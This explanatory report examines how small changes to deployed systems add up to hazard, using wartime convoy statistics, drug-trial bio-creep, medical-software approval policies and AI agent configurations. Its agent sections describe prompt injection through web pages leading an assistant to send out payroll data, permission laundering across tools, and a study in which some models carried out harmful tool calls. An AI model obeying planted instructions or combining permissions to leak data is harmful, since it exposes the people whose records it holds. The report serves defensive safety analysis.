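# How small configuration changes add up to hazard in complex deployed systems

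## What a small configuration change is and how it bears on hazard

People who run complex systems keep changing them long after someone first judged them safe. A navy adds ships to a convoy, an airline replaces a part, a chemical plant moves a pipe, and a software company gives one more tool to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Most of these changes are small, and whoever approves one usually has decent reasons to think it is harmless. But after thirty or forty of them, the chance of serious harm may be many times higher than it was at the start, or many times lower, and nobody may have worked out which.

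### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In a convoy, for instance | In an AI coding agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The state of a system at a given time: its composition, tooling and permissions, with the settings that govern them | Forty merchant ships and six escorts, two of them with radar, under orders to keep to one route | One model with its instructions, an editor and a test program, and leave to alter one project's code |
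| Composition | Which units make up the system, and how many | The number of merchant ships and of escorts | The model that writes the code and a second model that checks it |
| Tooling | The equipment, software and services those units can use | Radar, sonar, depth charges | Editor, command line, web search |
| Permissions | What a person, program or agent may reach or do | Whether an escort's captain may leave the convoy to chase a submarine | Whether the agent may publish code without a human's approval |
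| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | Submarines patrol the route | The agent can reach the password of the live customer database |
| Hazard rate | The expected number of harmful events per unit of operation | Ships lost per voyage | Damaging deletions per thousand runs |
| Risk | The severity of a harmful event combined with its probability | A small chance of losing a loaded tanker and its crew | A small chance of wiping every customer's records |

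The meanings of hazard and risk come from system safety engineering. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a briefing on the US Department of Defense standard of that name, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event resulting in death, injury, damage or loss. When a submarine attacks a convoy or a thief targets an agent, the attacker plans the event, so "unplanned" has to mean unplanned by the operator of the convoy or agent. Hazard rate doesn't include severity, so two configurations can have the same hazard rate but very different risk if the typical event is a spoiled test file in one and a wiped database in the other.

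Permissions separately determine which systems an agent can reach and which actions it may take in them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without settling what the agent has authority to do there.

Many things can change in an agent, and many of them are in what developers call the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose an inventory for agents with separate entries for the model, prompts (its standing instructions), tools, memory, step limit, approval rules, dealings with other agents and logs. They point out that an ordinary list of software parts may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can email a stranger without anyone's approval.

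A small configuration change alters one or two of these entries and looks minor to the person who approves it. The size of the edit is a poor guide to its effect. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' memories, reports a case in which removing a tool changed a model's choice of actions even though the model had never called that tool. A model typically receives the list of available tools along with its instructions, so removing a tool changes the model's input.

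### Three ways in which changes matter jointly

The simplest way small changes add up to hazard is accumulation. Each change moves the hazard rate by a few per cent, regardless of the other settings, and the percentages compound. Suppose a company lets its coding agent work on more projects, then run for longer between human checks, then start jobs at night when fewer staff are watching. Each step makes it slightly more likely that a mistake will cause harm. If the changes only accumulate, reversing one step removes only that step's share of the hazard.

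Changes can also interact, so the effect of one depends on whether another has been made. Radar lets an escort find a surfaced submarine at night, and permission to leave the convoy lets the escort chase it. That permission could save ships if the escort has radar, but may otherwise only open a gap in the screen of warships. For agents, the worrying interactions are those that make a combination more dangerous than its parts. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a case in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing every tool's checks along the way. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the problem more generally, as a sequence of individually authorised calls that can add up to more permission than any one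 policy was meant to grant.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the idea formally. Take two abilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, a forbidden outcome *f*, and a rule that fires only when everything on its left-hand side is present:

{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*

An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot reach *f*, but an agent with both satisfies the rule and can. A diagram whose arrows each run from one ability to another cannot express this without an artificial extra node, because each arrow means that the first ability is sufficient by itself. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades, and claims novelty for the formal treatment of AI agents. The proof shows that parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together, but not how often this happens. Spera found "and" rules of this sort in 42.6 per cent of the multi-tool task records examined,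 but such a rule may be harmless, for example one that requires both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often skills that pass a safety check alone become risky in combination. Skills are add-on bundles of instructions and scripts that users install in agents. The study collected 1,520 of them from one public registry, and an automatic check passed 651 as safe on their own, where "safe" means only that the skill's abilities matched none of ten forbidden combinations. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and the same check flagged 22.25 per cent of them. When people audited a sample, only about 18 per cent of the flagged combinations were real risks, which on a further assumption comes to roughly 4 per cent of all pairs. That amounts to thousands of risky pairs in one registry, and a check of one skill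 at a time cannot detect any of them.

Whether an agent acted on such a combination depended more on the model than on the pair. Given a selected set of risky pairs and an explicit request, Haiku 4.5 issued the harmful tool call in all 39 direct trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. So the installed skills determine what an agent could do, but a later change of model, which a different team might make to cut costs, can determine whether the agent does it.

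The remaining way a change can bear on hazard is by making the old safety record inapplicable, so that ten thousand uneventful runs become weak evidence about the next one. The hazard rate may be unchanged, but the operator no longer has grounds for believing so. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with safety gates, which are rules that block certain actions. The researchers had a log of 7,200 episodes from an agent working in a sealed test environment, and wanted to know whether to adopt either of two new gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. The log could not settle either decision, because it contained no record of what the agent does after such a refusal. Episodes that the new gate would not affect were still usable, however, so the researchers had to rerun only the blocked ones, from saved states, to reach the same decisions as a live test.

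A change of model version is a harder case because it can affect every episode. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* found that the rate at which OpenAI models carried out planted instructions did not steadily rise or fall with each release, so a good result for one version did not predict a good result for the next. The study concludes that developers must evaluate safety again for each version.

### Changes that lower hazard

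Some configuration changes reduce hazard. A convoy that gains an escort is probably safer, and so is an agent that loses access to a password it never needed. Changes made in a single month can include some that raise hazard and others that lower it, so the quantity to estimate is the net effect of all changes since the system's starting configuration.

Competent people can disagree even about whether a change raises or lowers hazard. Late in 1942 the British Admiralty proposed to sail an Arctic convoy of thirty-one ships with an escort on the summer scale. The fleet commander replied, in a despatch that The Gazette later printed, that experience with a recent convoy had confirmed his view that nobody could handle a convoy that large. He signalled that he would limit the number of ships.

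Most incidents may well result from a migration toward states of higher risk, a claim by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that is repeated in ISC Safety Lore's *Key lessons from incidents relating to creeping changes* (2019), a bulletin for process engineers. It does not follow that most changed systems grow more dangerous, because a plant that drifts toward lower risk tends to have fewer incidents to investigate. Writers on industrial safety still tend to assume that gradual changes increase risk.

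### Why the total escapes notice

Creeping change, a term from heavy industry, is an accumulation of small changes that adds up to a large one without a hazard review of the whole. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015), written for Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, describes changes so gradual that nobody has assessed the risk of the result. Problems often arise, it adds, when many types of change occur at once, because the interactions are hard to assess. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) warns that conventional hazard studies may have trouble detecting such changes, which is why industry has devised special reviews for them.

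Both texts refer to changes that are unplanned and unseen, such as corrosion. A new permission for a software agent is planned and visible, since someone requested it, someone else approved it, and there is probably a dated record. But nobody planned what such changes add up to.

Small changes add up unnoticed because reviewers compare each new version with the one just before it, and the difference is nearly always small. They make this comparison as part of management of change, the formal procedure by which engineers review a proposed change before making it. Last year's reviewer made the same comparison for last year's change, and may now work in another department or have left the company.

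The bulletin on creeping changes describes an oil refinery fire in June 2000. In the 1950s, fitters installed a pipe connection incorrectly, and insulation then hid it. Some time before 1986, changes to the pipework, including the removal of a valve, left the connection without enough support. In the late 1990s, the unit ran badly and was started and stopped much more often, which repeatedly stressed the metal. The combination probably caused the pipe to fail. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, uses the term "incubation period" for a time when events that contradict people's beliefs about the hazards build up unnoticed.

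Keeping a baseline does not by itself solve this problem. NIST, a US government standards body, defines a *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at one point in time and that can change only through change control. But the guidance for a security control that ATO Pathways reproduces requires organisations to create new baselines as their systems change. That is sensible for rebuilding a server, but it also means that comparing a system with last month's baseline shows only the changes made since then.

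A fixed baseline is the last configuration that someone fully assessed, kept as the point of comparison for all later changes. The Pentagon's standard has a similar concept. Rodriguez explains that the first assessment of a hazard, or "initial risk", sets a fixed baseline for that hazard, while "event risk" applies to one specified configuration of hardware and software. Experimenters routinely use fixed baselines too. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, every condition shared the same instructions, the same two tools and the same fixed search results for each question, and only the contents of the agent's memory differed.

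Software can list configuration changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 artificial changes to their inventories of 13 open-source agents, and their comparison program identified the type of change correctly every time. This was a fairly easy test of spotting edits to declared entries. Someone still has to judge the combined effect of several edits.

### An agent that gains three permissions

Imagine an office assistant built on a language model. In January its owners let it read the staff's private files, including contracts and payroll, so that it can answer questions about them. It shows each answer only to the employee who asked. The data team reviews and approves the change.

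In March the assistant starts reading outside web pages. It doesn't fetch them itself but reads saved copies from a separate service. A stranger can hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to look up salaries and pass them on. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that it works because language models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions in the text they read. In March the assistant may obey and look up the salaries, but it has no way to send them anywhere.

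In May the assistant gains the ability to send messages, so that employees have less copying and pasting to do. The reviewer compares May's configuration with April's and finds an email function like the one every employee already has. But the assistant can also read web pages and open the payroll file, so a hidden instruction in a web page can now make it send the payroll figures out in a message.

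The path required all three permissions, and messaging completed it only because it was granted last. Had the owners granted messaging in January and file access in May, file access would have completed it. Three permissions, each granted or withheld, allow eight configurations, and the path is open in only one of them. A reviewer who tested each permission alone and then each pair would miss it. A reviewer in May who compared the assistant with a fixed baseline from before January would see all three grants together.

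Real agents can reach that state sooner. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen information, for instance inside the address it requests. If the assistant had fetched pages itself from addresses it wrote, the March change would have granted two permissions while appearing to grant one. Even with the path open, a leak happens only if a stranger plants the text and the model follows it. But the hazard rate for this kind of theft, which was zero in April, is now above zero.

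Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the example into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. A further configuration change can also reduce the hazard. The assistant's owners could restrict it to trusted pages, remove its access to the private files, or have a person approve each message. Slides from UT Austin apply the rule to coding agents, whose task often determines one of the properties. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrustworthy input, so its owners must hide the passwords or cut off network access. Meta acknowledges that the rule covers only the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and that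 a user may approve a message without reading it.

### What evidence can answer

Arithmetic and simulation can show how large a total a set of assumed small effects would produce. Learning whether a real change in composition or tooling was accompanied by fewer losses requires operational statistics, and the richest come from wartime convoys, where the enemy was changing too. Nuclear operators calculate the risk of particular plant configurations, which shows what it takes to keep a running total. Accident investigations reconstruct how particular changes combined in one disaster, but they cannot give a rate because they start from the disaster. Industrial reviews show how people look for a total that nobody has assessed, and records of software faults and outages can indicate how often a failure needs more than one condition at once. For AI agents, researchers can run experiments that change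 one part and hold everything else fixed. Incident reports published by developers can establish that a combination of permissions did harm in practice, but seldom how many runs caused none.

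## How small changes add up in arithmetic and simulation

An analyst can calculate what a series of small changes would do to a system's hazard rate without knowing anything about the particular system, given an assumption about how the effects combine. Depending on that assumption, twenty changes of 5 per cent can double the rate, nearly triple it or leave it roughly the same.

### Four models

Suppose that an AI agent service causes one harmful event per thousand runs, typically something minor like a deleted file. Its owners then add twenty tools, and each tool opens a separate path to harm that produces another 0.05 events per thousand runs. Hazards on separate paths add up:

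λ = λ₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here λ₀ is the original hazard rate and each *a* is the contribution of one change. Twenty changes that each add 0.05 raise the rate from 1 to 2 per thousand runs.

Other changes bear on every path at once. If the agent runs for longer between human checks, a mistake of any kind has longer to do damage. Effects like this multiply:

λ = λ₀ × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If each of twenty changes raises the hazard rate by 5 per cent and the increases compound, the final rate is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 times the original. The gap between adding and compounding widens with the number of changes. Forty such changes would triple the rate if the increases add, and multiply it by about seven if they compound. Reductions also compound, so twenty reductions of 5 per cent leave about 36 per cent of the original rate.

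The arithmetic of barriers is harsher. Say that four barriers protect a live database from an agent: a permission check, a second model that reviews commands, a human approval and a backup. Each fails one time in a hundred, and harm occurs only if all four fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of joint failure is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ = 0.01⁴

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that four teams each make their own barrier a bit cheaper, and each barrier fails twice as often as before. Every team can truthfully report that its barrier still works 98 times in a hundred and that three others stand beside it. But joint failure is now 2⁴ = 16 times as likely.

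Real barriers are seldom independent. All four may rely on one login service, so that an attacker who takes over the service defeats the lot. If *c* is the probability of such a shared failure, then

P = c + (1 − c) × p₁p₂p₃p₄

If *c* is only one in 10,000, P is also about one in 10,000, which is ten thousand times the estimate that assumed independence. Each barrier tested alone would fail about 1.01 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, a difference that hardly any test would detect. Moving four barriers onto one login service could therefore do far more damage than visibly weakening one of them. Doubling all four separate failure rates, which multiplied P by sixteen under independence, raises it by only about 0.15 per cent when the shared cause dominates.

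When a single failure is enough to cause harm, overlap between failures lowers the combined risk instead. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes two statistical tests for whether one drug product delivers its active substance as well as another. Each test wrongly declares a match about 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who applies the second test whenever the first finds no match has two chances to be wrong. If the errors were independent, the combined error rate would be about 9.75 per cent. The actual rate was 5.87 per cent, presumably because the tests tend to go wrong on the same data. That still exceeds the 5 per cent limit, which each test alone roughly met.

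The remaining model allows for interaction. It multiplies the separate effects as before, then adds a further factor for each pair of changes:

λ = λ₀ × (product of all rᵢ) × (product of all sᵢⱼ)

The factor sᵢⱼ equals 1 if changes *i* and *j* do not interact. If they do, it applies only when both are in place. Since *n* changes make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, ten changes make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Ten changes also make 120 triples and twenty make 1,140, and each triple could have a factor of its own. Ten changes of 5 per cent each compound to a factor of 1.63, but if just one of the 45 pairs has a factor of 10, the total is 16.3. Testing the ten changes one at a time would give no reason to expect this.

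Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that about 4 per cent of agent skill pairs are risky. Ten skills drawn at random from those they paired would then contain nearly two risky pairs on average. For ordinary software, records of past faults show more directly how common bad pairs are.

### Where the assumptions fail

None of this arithmetic uses data about a real system, so it cannot establish that any actual change raises the hazard rate by 5 per cent, or at all. It does show that a total need not be negligible just because every step is, and an operator can use it to work out how much evidence a claim would need.

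The figure of 2.65 holds only if all twenty changes raise the rate. If each change were instead equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 5 per cent, the chance that all twenty would raise it is about one in a million, and nearly three times in four the final rate would be between 0.80 and 1.19 times the original. The total effect therefore depends heavily on whether real changes tend to go in one direction. There is some reason to expect them to increase hazard when owners choose them to save money or to interrupt staff less often, because such gains often reduce a safety margin. Changes made by a team that spends a year closing security holes would mostly reduce hazard.

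Effects can also saturate. An agent that already obeys planted instructions 40 per cent of the time cannot become 2.65 times as likely to obey them, because the result would exceed 100 per cent. Likewise, a second way to get the same password adds little for a thief whose first way always works.

A single change can also have a large effect. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 as the language model in an agent that tests hypotheses. On one benchmark, the agent's estimated false positive rate rose from 8.2 to 78 per cent. Even a correctly measured effect may not last, because users, attackers and the rest of the system keep changing after approval.

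### Why single steps are invisible

Owners who count incidents instead of relying on assumptions can miss a small increase in harm, because counts also vary by chance. Suppose they compare the number of harmful events in equal numbers of runs before and after a change. If events occur independently, a count that averages D typically varies by about √D. A month that averages 100 events will therefore often have 90 or 110, so a rise from 100 to 105 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

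The number of events needed follows from a standard approximation. Let R be the true ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, and D the expected number of events in the earlier period, so that the later period should bring RD events. The logarithm of the observed ratio then has a variance of roughly

1/D + 1/(RD) = (1 + 1/R)/D

The owners want a 5 per cent significance level, which means one false alarm in twenty when nothing has changed, and 80 per cent power, which means they catch a real change four times out of five. For that, ln R must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. Solving for D gives

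D = 2.80² × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

| Changes of 5 per cent | Rate ratio R | Events needed before | Events needed after | Length of each period at 100 events a month before the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | About 6,400 | About 6,800 | More than 5 years |
| 5 | 1.28 | About 235 | About 300 | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 1.63 | About 53 | About 87 | 16 days |
| 20 | 2.65 | About 11 | About 30 | 3 to 4 days |

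Detecting a single step therefore requires about 6,600 harmful events in each period, while detecting the total effect of twenty steps requires about 40 in all. The approximation is rough for counts as low as 11, and events that arrive in clusters would raise every figure. Medical statisticians use the same reasoning for trials that count deaths or relapses. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) gives a requirement of 508 events overall for a ratio of 4/3, and the calculation here gives the same number for 90 per cent power if the events divide evenly between the two groups.

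To detect one 5 per cent step, the owners of this service would have to keep everything else unchanged for more than ten years. If they compare one month with the next, their chance of detecting the step is about 6 per cent, barely above the false alarm rate. They could make that comparison after each of twenty changes and see nothing unusual.

The combined effect of the changes can be detected within days, but only by comparing today's incident rate with the rate under the original configuration. This requires keeping a record of incidents from that configuration and continuing to use it as the baseline. The comparison doesn't show which change raised the rate, or whether the changes raised it at all, since attackers may have improved over the same twenty months. For rare disasters, even the combined effect is impractical to detect. An operation that has one serious accident a year would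 need about eleven years under each configuration to detect a 2.65-fold difference in the accident rate.

### The sliding comparison

A stricter reviewer might demand evidence for every update: the new version may be slightly worse than the present one, but no more than some margin *m*. This sounds prudent. However, the present version is itself the product of earlier updates, each of which was allowed to be slightly worse than its own predecessor. If every update uses its full allowance, the permitted loss after *n* updates is

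n × m if losses add, or (1 + m)ⁿ − 1 if they compound

If a reviewer allows each update to differ from a fixed baseline by at most *m*, the maximum total change stays at *m* however many updates there are. If the reviewer compares each update with the previous version instead, the reference point moves and the maximum grows with every update. The reviewer's rule can have the same wording in both cases.

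The problem is worse if the burden of proof is reversed, so that a change is accepted unless the incident data show that it did harm. With 100 events in the earlier month, a monthly comparison reliably detects only increases of about 44 per cent or more. Two increases of 40 per cent could both go undetected, and together they would nearly double the hazard rate.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical researchers have worried about the sliding comparison, which they call "bio-creep", for at least two decades. When an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers test a new drug against the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug only has to be not much less effective than the existing one, and it may have other advantages, such as fewer side effects. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, efficacy can decline from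 one generation to the next. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, raises this concern about coronary stents and implantable heart valves, where researchers may test each generation only against the one before.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, studied how often this would happen. They required each new drug to keep at least half the benefit of the current standard. In theory, that rule permits a rapid decline. Their first drug had a hazard ratio of 1.5, meaning that patients on placebo suffered the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Repeatedly halving the benefit on a logarithmic scale lowers the ratio to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05, which makes the last drug nearly worthless.

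The study simulated chains of eleven trials, one against placebo and ten against the current standard, with 1,000 chains for each combination of settings. Bio-creep was rare if a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In the worst case, where most candidate drugs were weak and each trial stopped after 100 events, 6 per cent of chains approved an ineffective drug, defined as one with a hazard ratio of 1.10 or less. In many settings, no chains did.

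The figure was probably this low, despite how much the rule permits, because the burden of proof fell on the new drug. Everson-Stewart and Emerson work through a lung cancer trial in which the new drug had to keep only half of the old one's benefit. After allowing for uncertainty in both the old and the new data, the new drug had to look slightly *better* than the old one to pass. When they ignored uncertainty about the old drug's effect and assumed that fewer and fewer patients responded to such drugs, up to 48 per cent of chains approved an ineffective drug and up to 36 per cent approved a harmful one.

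Even with the correct statistics, up to 16.3 per cent of chains approved an ineffective drug when the share of patients whom the drugs could help fell from 95 to 45 per cent over the chain. Larger trials reduced this error less than before, and the figure still reached 10.2 per cent with 500 events per trial. The calculation used the old drug's benefit from earlier trials, in which it had worked better. Software owners make a similar mistake if they assume a filter still works as well as it did against last year's attacks.

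The starting point mattered too. In one closely examined setting, the first trial had overestimated the first drug's benefit by more in the chains that later approved an ineffective drug than in the others. If the assessment of a fixed baseline overstates its safety, everything later compared with that baseline will also look safer than it is.

Gladstone and Vach found less reassuring results in real trials. For each of 174 non-inferiority trials, they calculated the probability that a treatment which passed was actually less effective than the existing one. The median was 56 per cent, assuming that 69 per cent of the treatments entering such trials are somewhat worse than the standard. Under a more optimistic assumption of 50 per cent, the average fell to 36 per cent. The two studies don't really conflict, because a drug can be a little worse than its predecessor, which is what Gladstone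 and Vach counted, and still be far from useless.

Bio-creep is more likely when trials compare treatments sloppily. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if a tenth of the patients end up on the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. Mixing the groups in this way tends to hide a benefit in an ordinary trial, but in a non-inferiority trial it hides a loss of effectiveness.

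Several proposed remedies keep the reference point fixed. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends that researchers base the permitted loss at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, which is about shortening courses of treatment, avoids step-by-step comparison by testing all the candidate durations in one trial.

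### Approval policies for medical software

A company can revise a program far more often than it can develop a new drug. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration was considering letting makers of medical software update their products under a procedure agreed in advance, without a new review each time. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied what would happen under various procedures.

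The study simulated programs that sort patients into sick and healthy. It measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version counted as acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other. The study compared six policies and ran each simulation 50 times.

In one simulation, each proposed version lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, with the losing measure alternating at each step. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the one before it, but every two steps lowered both measures by 0.0125. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improvement. The final specificity under each policy was as follows (sensitivity was almost identical).

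| Policy | After gradual deterioration | After rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | No better than guessing | 0.712 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| The same, but relax the limit after proven improvements | 0.782 | 0.799 |
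| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version consistently produced bio-creep. The policy approved almost nine updates on average, and specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719. The same policy did very well in the second simulation, presumably because it requires an update to be better on one measure and so rejects versions that are worse on both. This suggests that the danger comes from sequences in which every update brings a real improvement and a small loss elsewhere. Most changes to an agent's tools or permissions fit this pattern, since they are made to gain some benefit.

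Comparing each update with a fixed baseline stops a system from becoming much worse than it was at the start, but it does not protect later gains. In the second simulation the original program was poor, at 0.697, so a version could be much worse than the current one and still pass a comparison with the original. More than forty updates passed, and much of the improvement was gone by the end. An operator who has made a system safer should therefore either assess the improved configuration fully and adopt it as the new baseline, or follow the stricter policies here and compare each update with every version approved so far.

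Strict approval policies can lower performance. When the proposals were improving because the developer had more training data, the policy of approving everything averaged a specificity of 0.928 over the whole run. The policy that limited bad approvals averaged 0.858 because it delayed updates until there was proof, though all the policies that allowed updates ended at about the same level. In a simulation where conditions kept changing and inferior versions looked better at certain moments, the policy that limited bad approvals did worse than never updating, finishing at 0.632 compared with 0.772.

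Feng and colleagues concede that their stricter policies cannot control errors indefinitely without sacrificing much performance. They suggest that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. In this report's terms, the experts would set a new fixed baseline at each review.

### Later work

The stricter policies require fairly stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) relaxed this requirement by letting the software withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty. The approval procedure adjusts how cautious it is as results come in. If conditions shift only gradually, the average loss cannot exceed the penalty plus a chosen margin. In simulations, the procedure adapted to continuing drops in performance by withholding predictions more often.

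Another weakness is that good test data are scarce, so developers reuse them. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out that a developer who sees the results can gradually fit the program to the test. They restrict the feedback to whether each proposal was approved. Even so, each answer can influence the next proposal, so twenty proposals create 2²⁰ − 1, or more than a million, possible tests to allow for. Dividing the permitted error equally among these tests would make approval nearly impossible, so they propose a less wasteful way to divide it.

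*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses the detection problem more directly, by running the old and new models on the same inputs. Any difference in their error rates must come from the inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1 per cent of inputs, the new model's error rate can be at most one percentage point higher, and nobody has to check any answers to establish this. Where checking was necessary in the experiments, a median of 327 human labels was enough, compared with 2,906 when inputs were checked at random. This method is far better for detecting small changes than waiting for incidents, although its guarantees don't cover open-ended text that another model or a person has to judge. A precise comparison also doesn't fix the sliding reference by itself. Twenty correct certificates that each permit a loss of up to *m* still permit a total loss of nearly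 20*m*, unless somebody divides the margin among the updates.

Sun and colleagues avoid the sliding reference by holding every version to the same absolute limit. They also show why an ordinary test at each update is insufficient. If every proposed version is in fact unacceptable and each has a probability η of slipping through, the chance that at least one of G proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − η)ᴳ

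If the permitted chance of a mistake, η, stays at 5 per cent for each update, the chance of at least one mistake reaches 64 per cent after twenty proposals. The paper's remedy is to shrink the permitted chance with each update, in proportion to 1/r² for update number *r*. Because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, the chance of ever deploying a version above the limit stays below a chosen figure (0.5 per cent in the paper's experiments), however many updates anyone proposes.

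The new check was tested on two AI analysts, one judging whether drug products were equivalent and the other deciding whether to launch new features in a shopping application. A language model proposed ten successive updates to each analyst to make it more effective. Without the check, error rates that should have stayed at 5 per cent reached 9.8 per cent in the drug example and 18.3 per cent in the shopping one. With the check, error rates stayed at or below 4.5 per cent, and the analysts kept 82 and 96 per cent of the statistical power that the best valid updates could have given them.

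Sun and colleagues could generate as many test datasets as they liked with the right answer known in advance, which most operators can't do. Even so, their guarantee covers only the kinds of data they simulated. The owners of an agent that might delete a customer's records would need thousands of realistic situations in which it could do so to get the same assurance, and they would have to add new ones each time a change gave the agent something new to read or act on.

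## Wartime statistics on convoys and anti-submarine attacks

During the Second World War, German submarines (U-boats) attacked merchant ships so often that analysts could estimate from real losses how a change in a convoy's configuration affected its safety. Britain and the United States employed scientists for this work, which became known as operational research. The physicist Patrick Blackett, one of these scientists, headed the Royal Navy's research directorate. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) describes his report in favour of large convoys as perhaps his most famous of the war. Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946) set out the methods and many of the figures for the US Navy.

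### Convoy size

The argument for large convoys begins with how many chances a submarine has to find something. A hundred ships sailing alone give it a hundred chances, and the same ships in two convoys of fifty give it two. A convoy is visible from further away, mainly because at least one of its ships is usually making smoke, but the distance grows slowly. In their chapter *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that a submarine would sight a lone ship at 6 miles on average and a convoy of 64 ships at 23 miles. They therefore treat the range as proportional to the cube root of *n*, the number of ships in a convoy. Since *n* ships form one convoy instead of *n* separate targets, grouping them multiplies the number of sightings by

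n^(1/3) × 1/n = 1/n^(2/3)

This comes to a sixteenth for convoys of 64 ships and about a tenth for convoys of 30, a typical size.

The submarine must then reach a firing position. Aircraft should stop at least half of the submarines that try, and escorts at least half of the rest, which would leave a quarter. Sternhell and Thorndike raise this to about a half because a convoy is large and slow to turn. Once in position, the submarine does better against a convoy, because a torpedo that misses one ship may hit another. A torpedo fired at random from the side has about a 140 in 800 chance of hitting a ship in each column it crosses, so its chance over three columns is

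1 − (1 − 140/800)³ ≈ 0.44

Allowing for this, they estimated that a salvo fired at a convoy sank about twice as many ships as one fired at a lone ship. The loss rate in convoy should therefore be 1/10 × 1/2 × 2, or a tenth, of the rate for ships sailing alone.

The actual difference was smaller than estimated. In American waters in early 1942, ships in convoy suffered losses of 4 per cent a month and ships sailing alone 20 per cent, a ratio of one to five. To explain this, Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that the Germans gathered in "wolf packs", bringing an average of one extra U-boat to each convoy they sighted. They caution that the rough agreement between estimate and record does not prove that they have the mechanism right.

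By the same reasoning, losses per attack should stop rising once a convoy reaches a certain size, because a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can cross only three or four columns of ships. The records of 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943 fit this prediction. The last column of the table gives the losses divided by the midpoint of each size range.

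| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships lost per crossing | Approximate share of ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

A ship in one of the largest convoys faced little more than a third of the risk of a ship in one of the smallest, although the number of escorts hardly differed. When American submarines attacked Japanese shipping, which sailed in smaller convoys, they sank 0.23 ships per encounter with a lone ship, 0.71 with a convoy of five and 1.10 with a convoy of 15 to 20. At these sizes, the loss per convoy had not yet levelled off, but the risk to each ship still fell as convoys grew.

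The Atlantic figures leave out stragglers. They imply about 110 sinkings, while the study counted 160 in all, so stragglers may account for the rest. If large convoys had more stragglers, the table makes them look safer than they were. Sternhell and Thorndike thought this effect was small, since most ships straggled because of engine trouble, which does not depend on convoy size.

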